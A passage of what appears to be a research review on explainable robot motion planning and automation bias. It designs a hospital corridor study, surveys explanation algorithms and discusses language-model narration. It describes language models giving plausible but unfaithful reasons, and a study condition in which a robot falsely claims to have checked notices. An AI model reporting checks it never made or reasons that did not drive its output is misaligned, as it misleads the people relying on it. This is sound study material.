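Their data also allow another explanation, because nobody did the task without an aid. If people working alone would have scored about as well as those with the faulty aids, then the perfect aid raised scores and the faulty ones did no harm. If people working alone would have scored higher, the faulty aids misled their users. The study shows that the quality of the recommendation affected scores, but not which of these happened.

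A comparison group like the one suggested earlier, in which nurses choose a corridor before any robot has proposed one, can test this. If they nearly always avoid corridor A when it is closed, the information is good enough. If 30% choose it, the task is too hard or the notice is unclear, and the designer should fix the problem before adding the robot. Suppose that after the fix only 5% choose A, but 40% of nurses approve it when the robot proposes it. The 35-percentage-point difference is the effect of showing nurses the robot's plan.

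Part of that effect may not depend on the plan coming from a robot, because checking a finished plan is a different task from making one, and people may stick to any plan already in front of them. A third group could see the same routes described as a colleague's draft. If this group approves A as often as the robot group does, the nurses' mistake is not specific to automation.

The choice of participants can also affect how much automation bias a study finds. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that several studies that found automation bias used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The four surveyed studies that found no automation bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants having no incentive to check. The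 truck-dispatch participants were also crowd workers, and those who said they knew more about route planning trusted the aids more and performed worse, so testing participants' expertise is better than asking them about it.

### How many wrong plans, and when

A realistic error rate may be too low to measure over-reliance. If a robot is wrong 5% of the time, a participant has to judge 160 plans to see eight wrong ones. At 162 seconds per plan, the time Marquez and Cummings' participants took with the higher level of automation, this would take more than seven hours. With only 20 plans, each participant would see one wrong plan, so their over-reliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

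Making more plans wrong solves this problem but changes how people behave. Participants in the arm study saw the robot fail either a quarter or three-quarters of the time, and their errors differed between the two rates. Each truck-dispatch participant saw one perfect recommendation and three faulty ones, which gave them good reason to become suspicious. Their trust fell after the first map, regardless of the aid's accuracy. The aid's quality predicted participants' own scores on the first two maps but not on the last two, perhaps because they had begun to rely on it less. Researchers can still use a study with many wrong plans to compare groups, such as people with and without explanations, but they can't use it to predict how often nurses would approve bad routes from a robot that is rarely wrong.

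The first error should come at the same point for every participant, because the studies of failure and recovery suggest that people react differently to a robot that fails at once than to one that fails after a good start. Shuffling all the trials would show some participants an error immediately and others only after ten correct plans. Giving everyone the same number of correct plans before the first error avoids this. To study the effect of timing itself, the designer can randomly assign participants to an early or a late first error.

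Feedback is harder to arrange fairly because participants see the results only of routes they approve. A nurse who approves a bad route may watch the robot reach a closed door and learn that the plan was wrong. One who rejects a route never finds out whether it would have worked, so cautious participants learn less about the robot than trusting ones do. The designer can reveal the right answer after every trial, but later trials then partly measure how quickly people learn. Saving all feedback until the end keeps the trials more comparable, but it leaves out the learning that would happen in a real hospital.

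### Time pressure and a second task

How long people have to decide can change whether automation helps them. Marquez and Cummings describe an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which participants had between 20 and 125 seconds to re-plan a route. The most automated version supplied a usable route, but not the best one. It helped most when people had less than 30 seconds. With more time, the versions differed less, except at around one minute, when people with more automation did worse.

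A very short time limit makes it reasonable to accept the robot's plan without checking. To set a limit for the lunar planner, Cummings and colleagues first let 18 people take as long as they needed. Three-quarters finished within four minutes, so the researchers penalised participants in the main experiment for taking longer. In a study of automation bias, the limit should be long enough for nurses planning without the robot to find the right corridor.

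Participants with no other task may monitor the robot far more closely than they would on a ward. Kalliokoski and colleagues found that participants in their first experiment were fully engaged in navigation, so they ran a second experiment in which participants also had to spot animals in the forest and select the matching pictures from a list. They also replaced the green glow that had marked the toxic waste with a clicking sound, so that participants would not keep looking at the ground.

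Exposure to the waste was higher in the second experiment, but either the extra work or the change in the warning signal could explain this. Average workload ratings were about 50 out of 100 in both experiments, so spotting animals may have added little workload. Kalliokoski and colleagues do not report how many animals participants spotted, which would have shown whether they neglected one task for the other. A study with a second task should score both tasks and, if it tests the effect of workload, run the same trials with and without the second task.

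### A 20-trial corridor study

In each trial of the full corridor task, the robot proposes a route through corridor A (60 metres) or corridor B (75 metres), and the nurse accepts it or switches to the other corridor. The screen shows a labelled floor plan, the time, and a notice board. The instructions state that the notice board is always correct, that the robot's map may be out of date, and that the right route is the shortest one that obeys every notice. The robot is 60 centimetres wide and must not cross wet floors. Corridor B is always open and safe.

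| Trial type | Robot proposes | Notice board | Right answer | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right plan | A | Nothing about A | Accept | 5 |
| Right plan, closure over | A | A was closed until yesterday | Accept | 1 |
| Right plan, door wide enough | A | Temporary door in A, 80 cm wide | Accept | 1 |
| Right plan, floor dry | A | Floor in A was wet until an hour ago | Accept | 1 |
| Right plan, quiet hours over | A | A ward on A wanted no robots until an hour ago | Accept | 1 |
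| Right plan, closure on the robot's map | B | A is closed today | Accept | 3 |
| Outdated map | A | A is closed today | Reject | 3 |
| Infeasible | A | Temporary door in A, 50 cm wide | Reject | 1 |
| Unsafe | A | Floor in A is wet now | Reject | 1 |
| Ignores a preference | A | A ward on A wants no robots at this hour | Reject | 1 |
| Needlessly costly | B | Nothing about A | Reject | 2 |

The robot's plan is right in 12 of the 20 trials and wrong in eight. It is right in nine of the 15 trials where it proposes A and in three of the five where it proposes B. Both rates are 60%, so nurses can't do better by always favouring the shorter route. Four of the notices that mention A are harmless, so nurses have to compare the notice with the proposed route rather than reject A whenever a notice mentions it.

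The first four trials show correct plans, three ordinary ones and one in which the robot already knows about a closure. The fifth shows a wrong plan based on an outdated map, and the computer shuffles the other 15 trials separately for each nurse. To study the effect of an early error, a second robot group could see the first and fifth trials swapped, with everything else the same. Nurses get no feedback until the end. Between decisions, they answer short messages from the ward, and the software scores those answers too.

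A no-robot group sees the same 20 floor plans and notices, answers the same messages, and chooses between A and B. For this group, the outdated-map trials are identical to those in which the robot knows about the closure, because A is closed in both. The designer first tests the notices on a few nurses working without the robot, rewrites any that are often misread, and sets the time limit so that nearly all of these nurses can finish. Every group gets the same instructions about who is responsible for a failed delivery, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability.

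Three types of wrong plan appear only once per nurse, so this version can't show whether a particular nurse is worse at spotting wet floors than narrow doors. It can compare the types across a group, provided that the no-robot group found them equally easy. A designer who mainly wants to compare types could replace the inefficient plans and some of the outdated-map ones with more of the others, but would then have to rebalance the right plans so that nurses still can't tell from the proposed corridor whether a plan is right.

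## Producing explanations of planned motion

Nurses in the corridor task see which route the robot proposes, but not why the planner chose it. An explanation can help them catch a bad route if it contains information they can check against the notice board. The way the software produces the explanation largely determines whether it contains such information.

### Two questions and six kinds of answer

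A motion planner normally returns only a trajectory or a failure notice. Brandão and colleagues define explanations as answers to "why" questions about this output, and they concentrate on two: "Why did you fail?", for when the planner found no trajectory, and "Why A rather than B?", for when it returned trajectory A but the person expected B. Answers to the second question are contrastive explanations. B does not have to be a complete trajectory, because people may only want to know why the robot's hand took a certain path or why the robot avoided a certain spot.

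Brandão and colleagues describe six kinds of explanation, shown here with examples for a hospital robot.

| Kind of explanation | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | How much less A costs than B | "A is 15 metres shorter." |
| Constraint | What rules B out | "On B, the robot would hit a parked bed." |
| Algorithm setting | A setting that would have led the planner to B | "With 30 seconds to plan instead of 10, the planner would have found B." |
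| Robot design | A change to the robot that would make B work | "The robot is 10 cm too wide for the door on B." |
| Environment | A change to the surroundings that would make B work | "B would be free if someone moved the linen cart." |
| Clarification | A possible trajectory close to an impossible B | "B goes through a wall. Do you mean the route around it?" |

How useful an explanation is depends on what the person receiving it can change. A nurse can move a linen cart but probably can't change the planner's time limit, while a developer can. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues asked 29 motion planning experts for typical reasons why planners fail or return unexpected motion. This question drew most of the reasons that concerned the planning method, such as its time budget or starting trajectory. When asked which automatically generated explanations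 would be useful, many experts instead described the problem, such as how close an object was or how cluttered the space was. Several added that a message about conflicting constraints should also explain why they conflict.

### Why the planner failed

One way to explain a failure is to find out which constraints the planner would have to give up. Brandão and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated robot that has to grasp a water tap. Its hand must reach the tap, its body must not hit anything, and it must not move too far between one point of the trajectory and the next. Trajopt, the optimisation-based planner described earlier, finds no trajectory that does all three. Their algorithm then works as follows:

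1. It lists every subset of the constraints. Three constraints give eight subsets, including the full set and the empty one.
2. It solves the planning problem once for each subset. If a subset leaves out the target, the algorithm adds the distance from the target to the cost, so that the hand still ends up as close to the tap as possible.
3. It discards any solution with a collision. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest value of C[ξ] − β|H| + γD, where C[ξ] is the trajectory's cost, |H| is the number of constraints kept, D is the remaining distance from the target, and β and γ are positive weights.
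4. It reports which constraints it dropped and how far the hand is from the target.

For the tap, the answer was that the problem would be solvable without the limit on movement between points and with the target 15 centimetres away. This answer depends on the weights, since a higher γ favours solutions that end closer to the tap. The method also slows down as constraints are added, because each one doubles the number of subsets. Ten constraints would mean solving 1,024 problems.

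A second algorithm changes the starting trajectory instead of the constraints. Brandão and colleagues use it for the robot arm that had to move from above a table to below it. The algorithm tries random starting trajectories until one leads to a solution or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. If one succeeds, the message is that the original starting trajectory led to a dead end, and the person sees one that works. If none succeeds, the message is only that the problem is infeasible or hard, because failed attempts can't prove that no solution exists.

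Three experts who saw an explanation of this kind objected that the planner should have tried several starting trajectories by default. They are surely right when the user is a nurse, because once the planner has found a plan that works, only a developer needs to know why the first attempt failed.

Other methods look for a change to the surroundings or the robot. Liu and Brandão (2024) compute which objects are responsible for a failure and where they would have to be for the robot to succeed. One of their two methods uses evolutionary search. The other adjusts the trajectory and the objects together, and is 4,000 times faster but succeeds slightly less often. Wu and Brandão (2025) compute the smallest change to the robot's design that would make the task possible, so an explanation might be that certain parts of the arm are too short. *Explainable robotics*, the publication list of the research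 group Civic and Responsible AI, summarises both papers.

The object blocking a robot's route is not always the nearest one. *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a library robot that has no route to a bookshelf. A chair and a closed cabinet stand in front of it, and a cart stands further away. The software has a record of what people can do with each object, so it tests whether actions such as moving the chair or opening the cabinet would restore the route. If opening the cabinet would, the robot asks someone to open it.

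Sometimes several changes would each have prevented a robot's failure. *Why did I fail?* (2022) explains a failure by finding the closest situation in which the robot would probably have succeeded. In one example, a robot failed to stack a cube and would have succeeded by either releasing it from a different height or shifting it sideways. Both explanations are correct, and which one the software finds first depends on the order in which it searches the variables. Someone given only one explanation could easily mistake it for the whole cause.

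In a hospital, the reason for a failure may also be sensitive. In *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, Li, Siva and colleagues combined a planner that can prove no path exists with software that recognises where people are and what kind of setting they are in. The system, which they tested in a simulated medical environment, can explain that the robot failed because of privacy concerns.

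### Why the planner chose A rather than B

Brandão and colleagues' third algorithm answers the contrastive question. The person sets a few points, which the software joins into the expected trajectory B. If B violates a constraint, the algorithm looks for a feasible trajectory C close to B by solving the original problem with an extra cost for every departure from B. If B is feasible, C is the same as B. If the planner's trajectory A costs less than C, the algorithm gives that as the explanation. Otherwise, the explanation is that the planner would have needed a starting trajectory closer to C to find it.

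In one example, a robot reaches for a handle along a curved path, and a hypothetical user asks why it does not approach from the front. The user's path would make the robot bump into an object behind it. The software therefore asks whether the user means a similar path that avoids the collision, and adds that the robot's own path has a lower cost.

Now suppose that corridor A is closed, the robot proposes it anyway, and the nurse asks why the robot does not go through corridor B. B is feasible, so the algorithm compares 60 metres with 75 and returns the explanation that A is 15 metres shorter. This is true of both the robot's map and the building, so a nurse who checked the lengths would find them correct and still not learn that A is closed.

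The same algorithm would expose a different fault, a bad search. Suppose that A is open and the robot's map shows it as open, but the planner searches badly and proposes B. If the nurse asks about A, the algorithm finds that A has a lower cost than B, which shows that the planner missed a better route. Comparing costs can't reveal an error in the map, because both costs are calculated from that map.

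Sampling-based planners need a different method, because their results depend on how long they run. Brandão and colleagues gave one of them ten seconds to plan a reach towards a shelf, then simulated a user who asked why the robot did not pass the table on the left. The software ran the planner again with a much longer time limit and stopped it when its solution came close to the user's path, which took about 30 seconds. The explanation was that the planner would have found that path if it had been given 30 seconds. Three experts wanted to know why the path took longer to find, for example whether it led through a narrow passage.

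All contrastive explanations depend on somebody having an alternative in mind, and a nurse who accepts corridor A without thinking never asks "why not corridor B?" Many participants in the 2016 evacuation experiment had not noticed the exit signs. A study of automation bias should therefore not wait for participants to ask. The software can pick the next-best route itself and show the comparison along with the plan.

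### Inverse shortest paths

An ordinary shortest-path problem starts from the costs on a map and asks for the best path. The inverse problem starts from a path and asks for the smallest change in the costs that would make it the best one. Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, use this change to explain why B is not the best path on the current map. If *w* lists the current cost of each stretch of the map and *w′* lists the new costs, one version of the problem is:

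minimise Σ|*w′* − *w*| subject to *w′*(B) ≤ *w′*(P) for every other path P, with no negative costs

Here *w′*(B) is the total new cost of path B. The corridor example has only two paths. If their new costs are *a* and *b*, the problem is to minimise |*a* − 60| + |*b* − 75| while keeping *b* no greater than *a*.

The smallest total change that would make corridor B at least as good as corridor A is 15, and there are many ways to make it. For example, A could cost 75, B could cost 60, or both could cost 70. But none of these solutions involves a closure, and "B would be as good if A were 15 metres longer" is only a more complicated version of the cost explanation.

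To produce an answer the nurse can check, the designer has to let the solver change facts that people recognise instead of bare costs. Alsheeb and Brandão do this for roads in *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* (2023). They calculate a road's cost from its travel time and add a huge penalty, such as a million, if the road is temporarily closed or one-way in the wrong direction. The solver then looks for the fewest changes to closures, one-way rules, congestion and speed limits that would make the user's route the fastest. When they asked about a straighter route through central London, the answer was that Endell Street was closed and part of Long Acre was one-way.

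The corridor example needs only one such variable. Let *c* be 1 if the robot's map shows corridor A as closed and 0 if it shows it as open:

cost of A = 60 + 1,000,000 × *c*

The robot's map has *c* = 0, so A has a cost of 60 and the planner chooses it. Changing *c* to 1 raises the cost of A to 1,000,060, so the planner chooses B, which has a cost of 75. This single change gives the explanation: "The robot's map shows corridor A as open. If A were closed, B would be the best route." The nurse can compare the first sentence with the notice board and see that the map is wrong.

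Alsheeb and Brandão's method would need a small modification to produce this answer, because it does not let the solver close roads that lie only on the planner's route. The restriction makes sense for drivers, who are more likely to be unaware of a closure on the road they wanted to take. It also prevents the solver from making another route look better by closing a road on the planner's route, which is often easy to do. But a nurse checking for an outdated map needs the information that this restriction excludes.

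Lifting it creates a problem on longer routes. If a route runs through ten corridors and shares none with the nurse's preferred route, closing any of the ten would rule it out, so the solver has up to ten equally small explanations to choose from. If one of those corridors is actually closed and the solver picks at random, it will name the wrong corridor nine times out of ten. The nurse would check that corridor, find it open and perhaps approve the route with more confidence. It would be safer to show every assumption on a short route and, on a long one, to start with the parts of the map that change most often.

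Brandão and colleagues had the same difficulty on a map of a university campus, where the planner weighted each metre as 1 on easy ground and 8 on stairs and close to walls. Their explanations list the patches of ground that would have to change from hard to easy, or the reverse, for the user's path to become the best. In one example, the planner led the robot around a building, but the user expected it to take the stairs. The explanation was that two staircases would have to be easy ground. Another question had 22 equally short explanations. The researchers could list them all, though a person may learn less from 22 explanations than from one.

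The method also had to be fast enough for someone waiting for an answer. Comparing B with every possible path is impractical on a large map, so a faster algorithm adds competitors one at a time. It finds the current shortest path, works out the fewest changes to the map that make B at least as short, and then finds the shortest path on the changed map. If that path is not B, the algorithm adds it to the list of competitors and repeats the process. An explanation with 14 changes took half a second, compared with about 49 minutes for a more general method that searched through possible maps.

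Some questions have no answer of this kind. For example, if the user's path is a long detour, changing the terrain may not be enough to make it the best path. The algorithm can then suggest a similar path that it can explain, much like the clarifying question described earlier.

Drawing a whole path is also a lot of work for a busy user. Alsheeb and Brandão therefore let users name a single place and ask why the route does not pass through it. The simplest approach is to explain why the shortest path through that place is not the best route, but another path through the same place may have a simpler explanation. In one London example, the simplest approach produced an explanation with 11 changes, while a 20-second search over different paths found one with four.

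*Why did my robot choose this path* also uses inverse methods, to explain off-road routes in terms of elevation, terrain and what the robot can do. According to Civic and Responsible AI, Brandão and Setiawan (2022) adapted the idea to plans for several robots that must not collide. Their methods take the paths the user expected and find regions of the map that would have to be obstacles for those paths to be optimal.

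With several robots, people may also want to know whether the plan is safe. Two routes that cross on a floor plan look like a collision even if the robots pass the crossing minutes apart. One way to show that the robots won't collide is to split the plan into periods in which no two routes cross and draw a separate picture for each. A supervisor can then see at a glance that no lines cross in any picture.

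A more ambitious approach is to prove that the planner's answer is right. *Paths Proofs and Perfection* (2024) presents a system that shows, in steps that people can audit, that no better path exists under the given constraints. Such a proof would settle any doubt about the planner's search, but it wouldn't help with corridor A because it would be based on the same outdated map.

### Starting from what the nurse believes

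The same explanation can be useful to one nurse and pointless to another who already knows it. Model reconciliation tries to account for this by starting from the person's mental model of the problem and adding or removing facts until the planner's choice is the best one in that model too. The changed facts are the explanation. If a nurse believes that corridor A is still closed, the whole explanation can be that it reopened yesterday. Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni point out that this approach can also explain why B is not the best route when no change to the map would make it the best.

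The software needs information about what the nurse believes. Brandão and colleagues think this may be hard to get in motion planning, because it is difficult to tell which obstacles or constraints a person has overlooked. A designer can make assumptions instead. *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* describes a system that assumes the person asking has a particular objective, such as avoiding crowds, and works out the plan that person presumably has in mind. It then compares this plan with the robot's under both objectives. If the nurse was thinking of the closure, though, an explanation about crowds would not answer the nurse's question.

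For a study of automation bias, a more serious problem is that model reconciliation usually treats the planner's model as correct. When A is closed, the nurse's model differs from the robot's only about the closure, and the nurse is right. The method would try to correct the nurse by explaining that A is open. A nurse inclined to defer to the robot might then give up a true belief. The software can avoid this by presenting the disagreement as a question: "The robot's map shows A as open. Do you know of a closure?"

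### Narration by language models

All the methods so far compute a reason and can put it into a fixed sentence. A language model can write a new sentence for each situation, which is more flexible and sounds more natural. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a four-legged robot that guides blind people. Every two or three seconds, the software sends a language model a list of the objects the camera has detected, with their distances and positions. In two of the three versions they compared, it also sends the robot's planned path. The model replies in at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right", which the robot speaks aloud.

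Anyone who hears this will assume that the robot is moving right because of the chair. The language model's input contains no direct evidence of that. It includes the objects and the path, but not the costs the planner compared or the routes it rejected. The model could produce the same sentence from the same input if the robot were moving right only because its next turn is on the right.

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the planner's output. It can be faithful even when the planner's information about the building is wrong. For example, "The robot's map shows corridor A as open" is faithful on a day when A is closed, and it helps the nurse find the mistake. "The robot chose A because B is crowded" is unfaithful if the planner has no data on crowds, even if B is crowded. A nurse who looked into corridor B would find the explanation confirmed,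 although crowding played no part in the robot's choice.

People's opinions of an explanation can't show whether it is faithful. Young and colleagues asked 12 participants, ten of whom were sighted people wearing eye masks, to rate their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations. Satisfaction and trust rose together. A plausible but invented reason might well raise both, particularly among people who can't see what the robot is avoiding.

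There is some evidence that models also misread the motion itself. *Explainable robotics* summarises a 2026 study in which Wu, Zhang and Brandão tested how well four models that process images and text could reason about robot paths, for example about how close a path comes to an object. With the best prompting method and no extra training, Qwen2.5-VL was right 71.4% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a narrator that was wrong about more than a quarter of paths would give a nurse many false descriptions in a single shift.

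Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the stated cause and running the planner again. If the explanation is that the robot moved right because of a chair, they can delete the chair from the map. If the robot then goes straight, the chair mattered. If it still moves right, the explanation is doubtful but not necessarily false, because a cart behind the chair might force the same detour. Deleting each object separately and then both together would show whether it does.

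It is safer to let the planner or an inverse method compute the reason and use the language model only to phrase it. The phrasing still needs checking, because a model might shorten "the robot's map shows corridor A as open" to "corridor A is open", which sounds better but no longer lets the nurse see that the mistake could be in the map.

### Five conditions for the corridor study

To find out what an explanation contributes, a study has to compare it with other messages as well as with no message. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) developed explanations of robot failures for non-experts who have to help the robot recover, and compared messages that only reported a failure with messages that also gave the cause. The corridor study needs five conditions, each shown to a different group of nurses.

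| Condition | Message when the robot proposes A | Message when the robot proposes B |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | None |
| Placebo | "The planner selected this route by planning a way to the ward." | The same |
| Cost only | "This route is 60 metres long, 15 metres shorter than B." | "This route is 75 metres long, the shortest that the planner found." |
| Checkable | The cost message, plus "The robot's map shows no closure, narrow door, wet floor or quiet hours in A." | The cost message, plus "The robot's map shows A as closed." |
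| Wrong | The cost message, plus "The robot has read today's notices, and A is clear." | The cost message, plus "The robot has read today's notices, and A is closed." |

A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no useful information. If nurses accept more routes with the placebo than with no message, the presence of an explanation has made them more willing to agree. The cost message adds true information, but nothing that could reveal an outdated map. The checkable message adds the assumptions, which nurses can check to find out whether the map is outdated.

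The wrong explanation is unfaithful because it says the robot checked the notice board, which the robot in this study never reads. It imitates a system that writes fluent explanations but reports checks nobody made. Whenever the robot proposes a wrong route, the explanation contradicts the notice board in front of the nurse, so this condition shows whether nurses compare the explanation with the board or accept it without checking. Because this condition deceives participants, the researchers should tell them the truth at the end.

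The checkable message must not reveal whether the proposed route is right. It cannot mention closures only in the trial where the robot proposes A and A is closed today, because a real robot with an outdated map could not single out that trial. In the table, the robot gives the same message whenever it proposes A, whether or not the route is right. Whenever it proposes B, its map shows A as closed, although in two trials that closure has already ended. Nurses therefore always need the notice board to decide.

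The messages should appear at the same moment as the route and be about equally long, because a longer message gives people more time to look at the screen. In Young and colleagues' comparison, the version with the most camera images per explanation also spoke more often than the others, so any difference in ratings could come from the images or the more frequent speech. In the corridor study, the designer can lengthen the placebo and cost messages with neutral details, such as the name of the ward.

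The checkable message might still work as a reminder to look at the notice board rather than as an explanation, because it mentions closures and wet floors just before the nurse decides. The "Verify" prompts in Skitka's flight task did not reduce errors, but a reminder that names particular hazards might. To test this, a sixth group could see the cost message followed by "Notices may mention closures, narrow doors, wet floors or quiet hours." If this group catches as many bad routes as the group with the checkable message, the nurses did not need to know what was on the robot's map.

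## Testing whether people understand the motion

A study needs separate measures of understanding (questions with right answers), satisfaction (ratings) and reliance (decisions about plans), because an explanation can succeed on one and fail on another. A nurse may find the robot's message clear and helpful but wrongly believe that the robot reads the notice board. Another nurse may understand exactly how the planner chose the route and approve it anyway because a patient is waiting.

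### Questions for the corridor task

The table gives a sample question for each of five kinds of comprehension test.

| Test | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the path | "A notice says that corridor A reopened this morning, but the robot's map still shows it as closed. Which corridor will the robot propose?" | B |
| Name the cause of a failure | "The robot set off through A and stopped at a door that today's notices list as locked. Why did it choose A?" | Its map did not show the closure |
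| Say what would make another route best | "The robot's map shows both corridors as open. Which change to the map would make B the best route: closing A, or making B 10 metres shorter?" | Closing A, because B would otherwise still be 5 metres longer |
| Spot a poor plan | "The robot proposes B, and there is no notice about A. Is this the best route?" | No, A is open and 15 metres shorter |
| Situation awareness | (The screen goes blank while the robot is driving.) "Which corridor is the robot in, and does any notice concern the stretch ahead?" | Depends on the trial |

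The prediction question separates what the robot will do from what it ought to do. Corridor A is the better route, but the planner works from the map, so the robot will propose B. The question also helps show whether nurses in the wrong-explanation group believed the robot had read today's notices, because anyone who believed this would probably answer A.

Nurses should answer most of these questions after the 20 trials, since an earlier question about closures would remind them to look for closures. Situation awareness changes from moment to moment, so the software has to pause the task to test it. A separate group can do the version with pauses so that the reminders don't affect the main results.

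The questions should describe situations that the robot's messages did not cover. Otherwise, nurses could answer by repeating a message they had not understood. The group without explanations has to answer the same questions, because its answers show how much nurses can work out from the floor plan and the instructions alone.

It also helps to ask nurses how sure they are of each answer. Zou and Borst (2025) measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*. A nurse who is 90% sure of the false belief that the robot reads the notice board has little reason to look at the board, while one who is 30% sure may still check it.

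### Legible motion

A robot's motion can itself work as an explanation without words. Legibility is how early and how surely an observer can infer the robot's goal from its motion. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa proposed a way to calculate it in 2013. They assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, and so favour the goals for which its path so far makes sense. With slightly different symbols, the formula in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) is:

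P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − C\*(Q→G)) / exp(−C\*(S→G))

The robot started at S and is now at Q, and G is one of its possible goals. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, C\*(Q→G) is the lowest possible cost of going from Q to G, and C\*(S→G) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. Together, the three costs measure how far the robot has gone out of its way if G is its goal. P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved. The sign ∝ means that one calculates the right-hand side for every possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

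Suppose a robot faces a wall 4 metres away with two ward doors in it, one 3 metres to the left of centre and one 3 metres to the right. Each door is 5 metres from the robot, the cost is the distance in metres, and the observer has no prior reason to favour either door. The robot drives one metre straight towards the right-hand door. That door is now 4 metres away, so the robot has wasted no distance if it is going there. The left-hand door is 4.82 metres away, so the robot has wasted 0.82 metres if that is its goal. The probabilities of the right-hand and left-hand doors are proportional to exp(0) = 1 and exp(−0.82) = 0.44, so the right-hand door has a probability of 1/1.44, or 69%.

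If the robot instead drives its first metre to the right, parallel to the wall, it adds 0.47 metres to the trip to the right-hand door and 1.66 metres to the trip to the left-hand one. The probability that it is heading for the right-hand door is then 77%. The observer can be surer of the goal, but the robot travels 5.47 metres instead of 5.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole trip, which lasts from time 0 to time T:

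legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) × (T − *t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ (T − *t*) d*t*

The weight T − *t* is largest at the start, so a path scores well if it makes the goal obvious early. Maximising this score alone could produce very long, exaggerated paths. Dragan and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the path's cost, according to *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020).

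Legible motion differs from predictable motion, which is the motion an observer who already knows the goal would expect, usually the most efficient path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. A straight reach is predictable, but for a while it could be heading for either object. A reach that curves away from the wrong object early is less efficient but more legible. The robot at the two doors faces the same choice between driving straight and driving sideways first.

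In the corridor task, the nurse knows that the robot is going to the ward but not which route it will take. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls this problem plan legibility, where the robot chooses a plan that leaves an observer who knows the goal with less doubt about how it will get there. A designer could adapt the formula by treating corridors A and B as the two possibilities. A robot that moved to one side of the lobby well before the corridors divided would give a watching nurse more time to press "stop". But the nurse would learn only that the robot was about to enter corridor A, and would still have to know that A was closed.

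In shared control, a complete path can't be scored when a person keeps changing it with a joystick, so *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) scores one robot action at a time. It takes the likelihood of the action if the user were pursuing the goal the robot has inferred, and divides it by the likelihood if the user were pursuing the goal most easily confused with that one. The score is the logarithm of this ratio, so a negative score means the action fits the other goal better.

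All of these scores are predictions of what observers will infer, which a study still has to test. In the original test by Dragan and colleagues, participants watched the first part of a recorded reaching motion, predicted the goal, and rated their confidence. The path prediction question above is the same kind of test.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

People who share a space with a robot have to react to its motion as well as interpret it. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 participants walk back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end. Each time, they met a robot head-on. Every participant encountered five versions of the robot, in varying order.

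For each encounter, the researchers calculated the time from when the person and the robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance (at least 0.8 metres between their centres) to when they were closest. A longer time means the person and the robot resolved the conflict earlier.

| What the robot's motion signalled | Conflict resolved before closest point | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
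| Its destination | 0.08 seconds | 4.62 |
| Nothing: it only avoided collisions and drove efficiently | 0.28 seconds | 5.05 |
| A passing side chosen at random in advance | 1.22 seconds | 5.05 |
| The side that the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 seconds | 5.66 |
| The passing side that was emerging from both their movements | 1.63 seconds | 5.75 |

Signalling the destination did not help, probably because it was already obvious. The robot always drove to the other end of the hallway, and the efficient path there was also the most legible one. Participants needed to know on which side it would pass. Signalling even a randomly chosen side led to earlier resolution than giving no signal, so the benefit did not come only from following the local custom about sides.

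However, the timing measure depends on the robot's movement as well as the person's understanding. If the robot moves aside early, the predicted gap widens even when the person has understood nothing. The robot did 23% of the avoiding in the version with the longest time and 9% in the version that signalled its destination. Goyal and colleagues also added this analysis after their planned ones, which makes it more tentative.

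Their planned measure of understanding was a rating of the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". Ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, possibly because "where" suggests the destination, which was obvious in every version. A direct test would stop the encounter partway through and ask which side the robot was about to pass on.

A second group of 45 people did the task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only the two versions that adapted to the person's movements and the one that signalled nothing. Conflicts again resolved earlier with the adaptive versions, 1.78 and 2.35 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds without signalling. People also walked significantly less abruptly with the best adaptive version than without signalling. Undistracted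 people had rated the adaptive versions as more competent, but the distracted group's ratings did not distinguish the versions, so questionnaires alone would have missed the benefits of legible motion.

Goyal and colleagues represent distraction by dividing the costs in the observer's formula by a number λ, which is larger for less attentive people. In the example of the two doors, raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers the probability the observer assigns to the right-hand door from 69% to 55% after the robot has travelled one metre in a straight line. The experiment cannot show whether this effect occurs, because nobody asked participants what they had inferred. It found no evidence that distraction changed the benefit of legible motion, but the distraction may have been mild, since 91% of participants answered every question about the passage correctly and the robot moved at only a third of a metre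 per second.

### Previews in augmented reality

A preview can show the whole path before the robot moves, so the observer does not have to infer it. *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a person wearing a headset sees a virtual robot move along the planned path. In augmented reality, the virtual robot appears in the real room. The person can check how close it comes to each object, add or move virtual obstacles, ask for a new plan, and send the chosen plan to the physical robot.

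Unlike legible motion, this could help when the map is outdated. A nurse standing in corridor A would see the virtual robot drive through a barrier missing from the robot's map, and could add the barrier and request another route. But a nurse at a desk, looking at a preview drawn from the same map, would see a smooth trip through an empty corridor, which would make the bad route more convincing.

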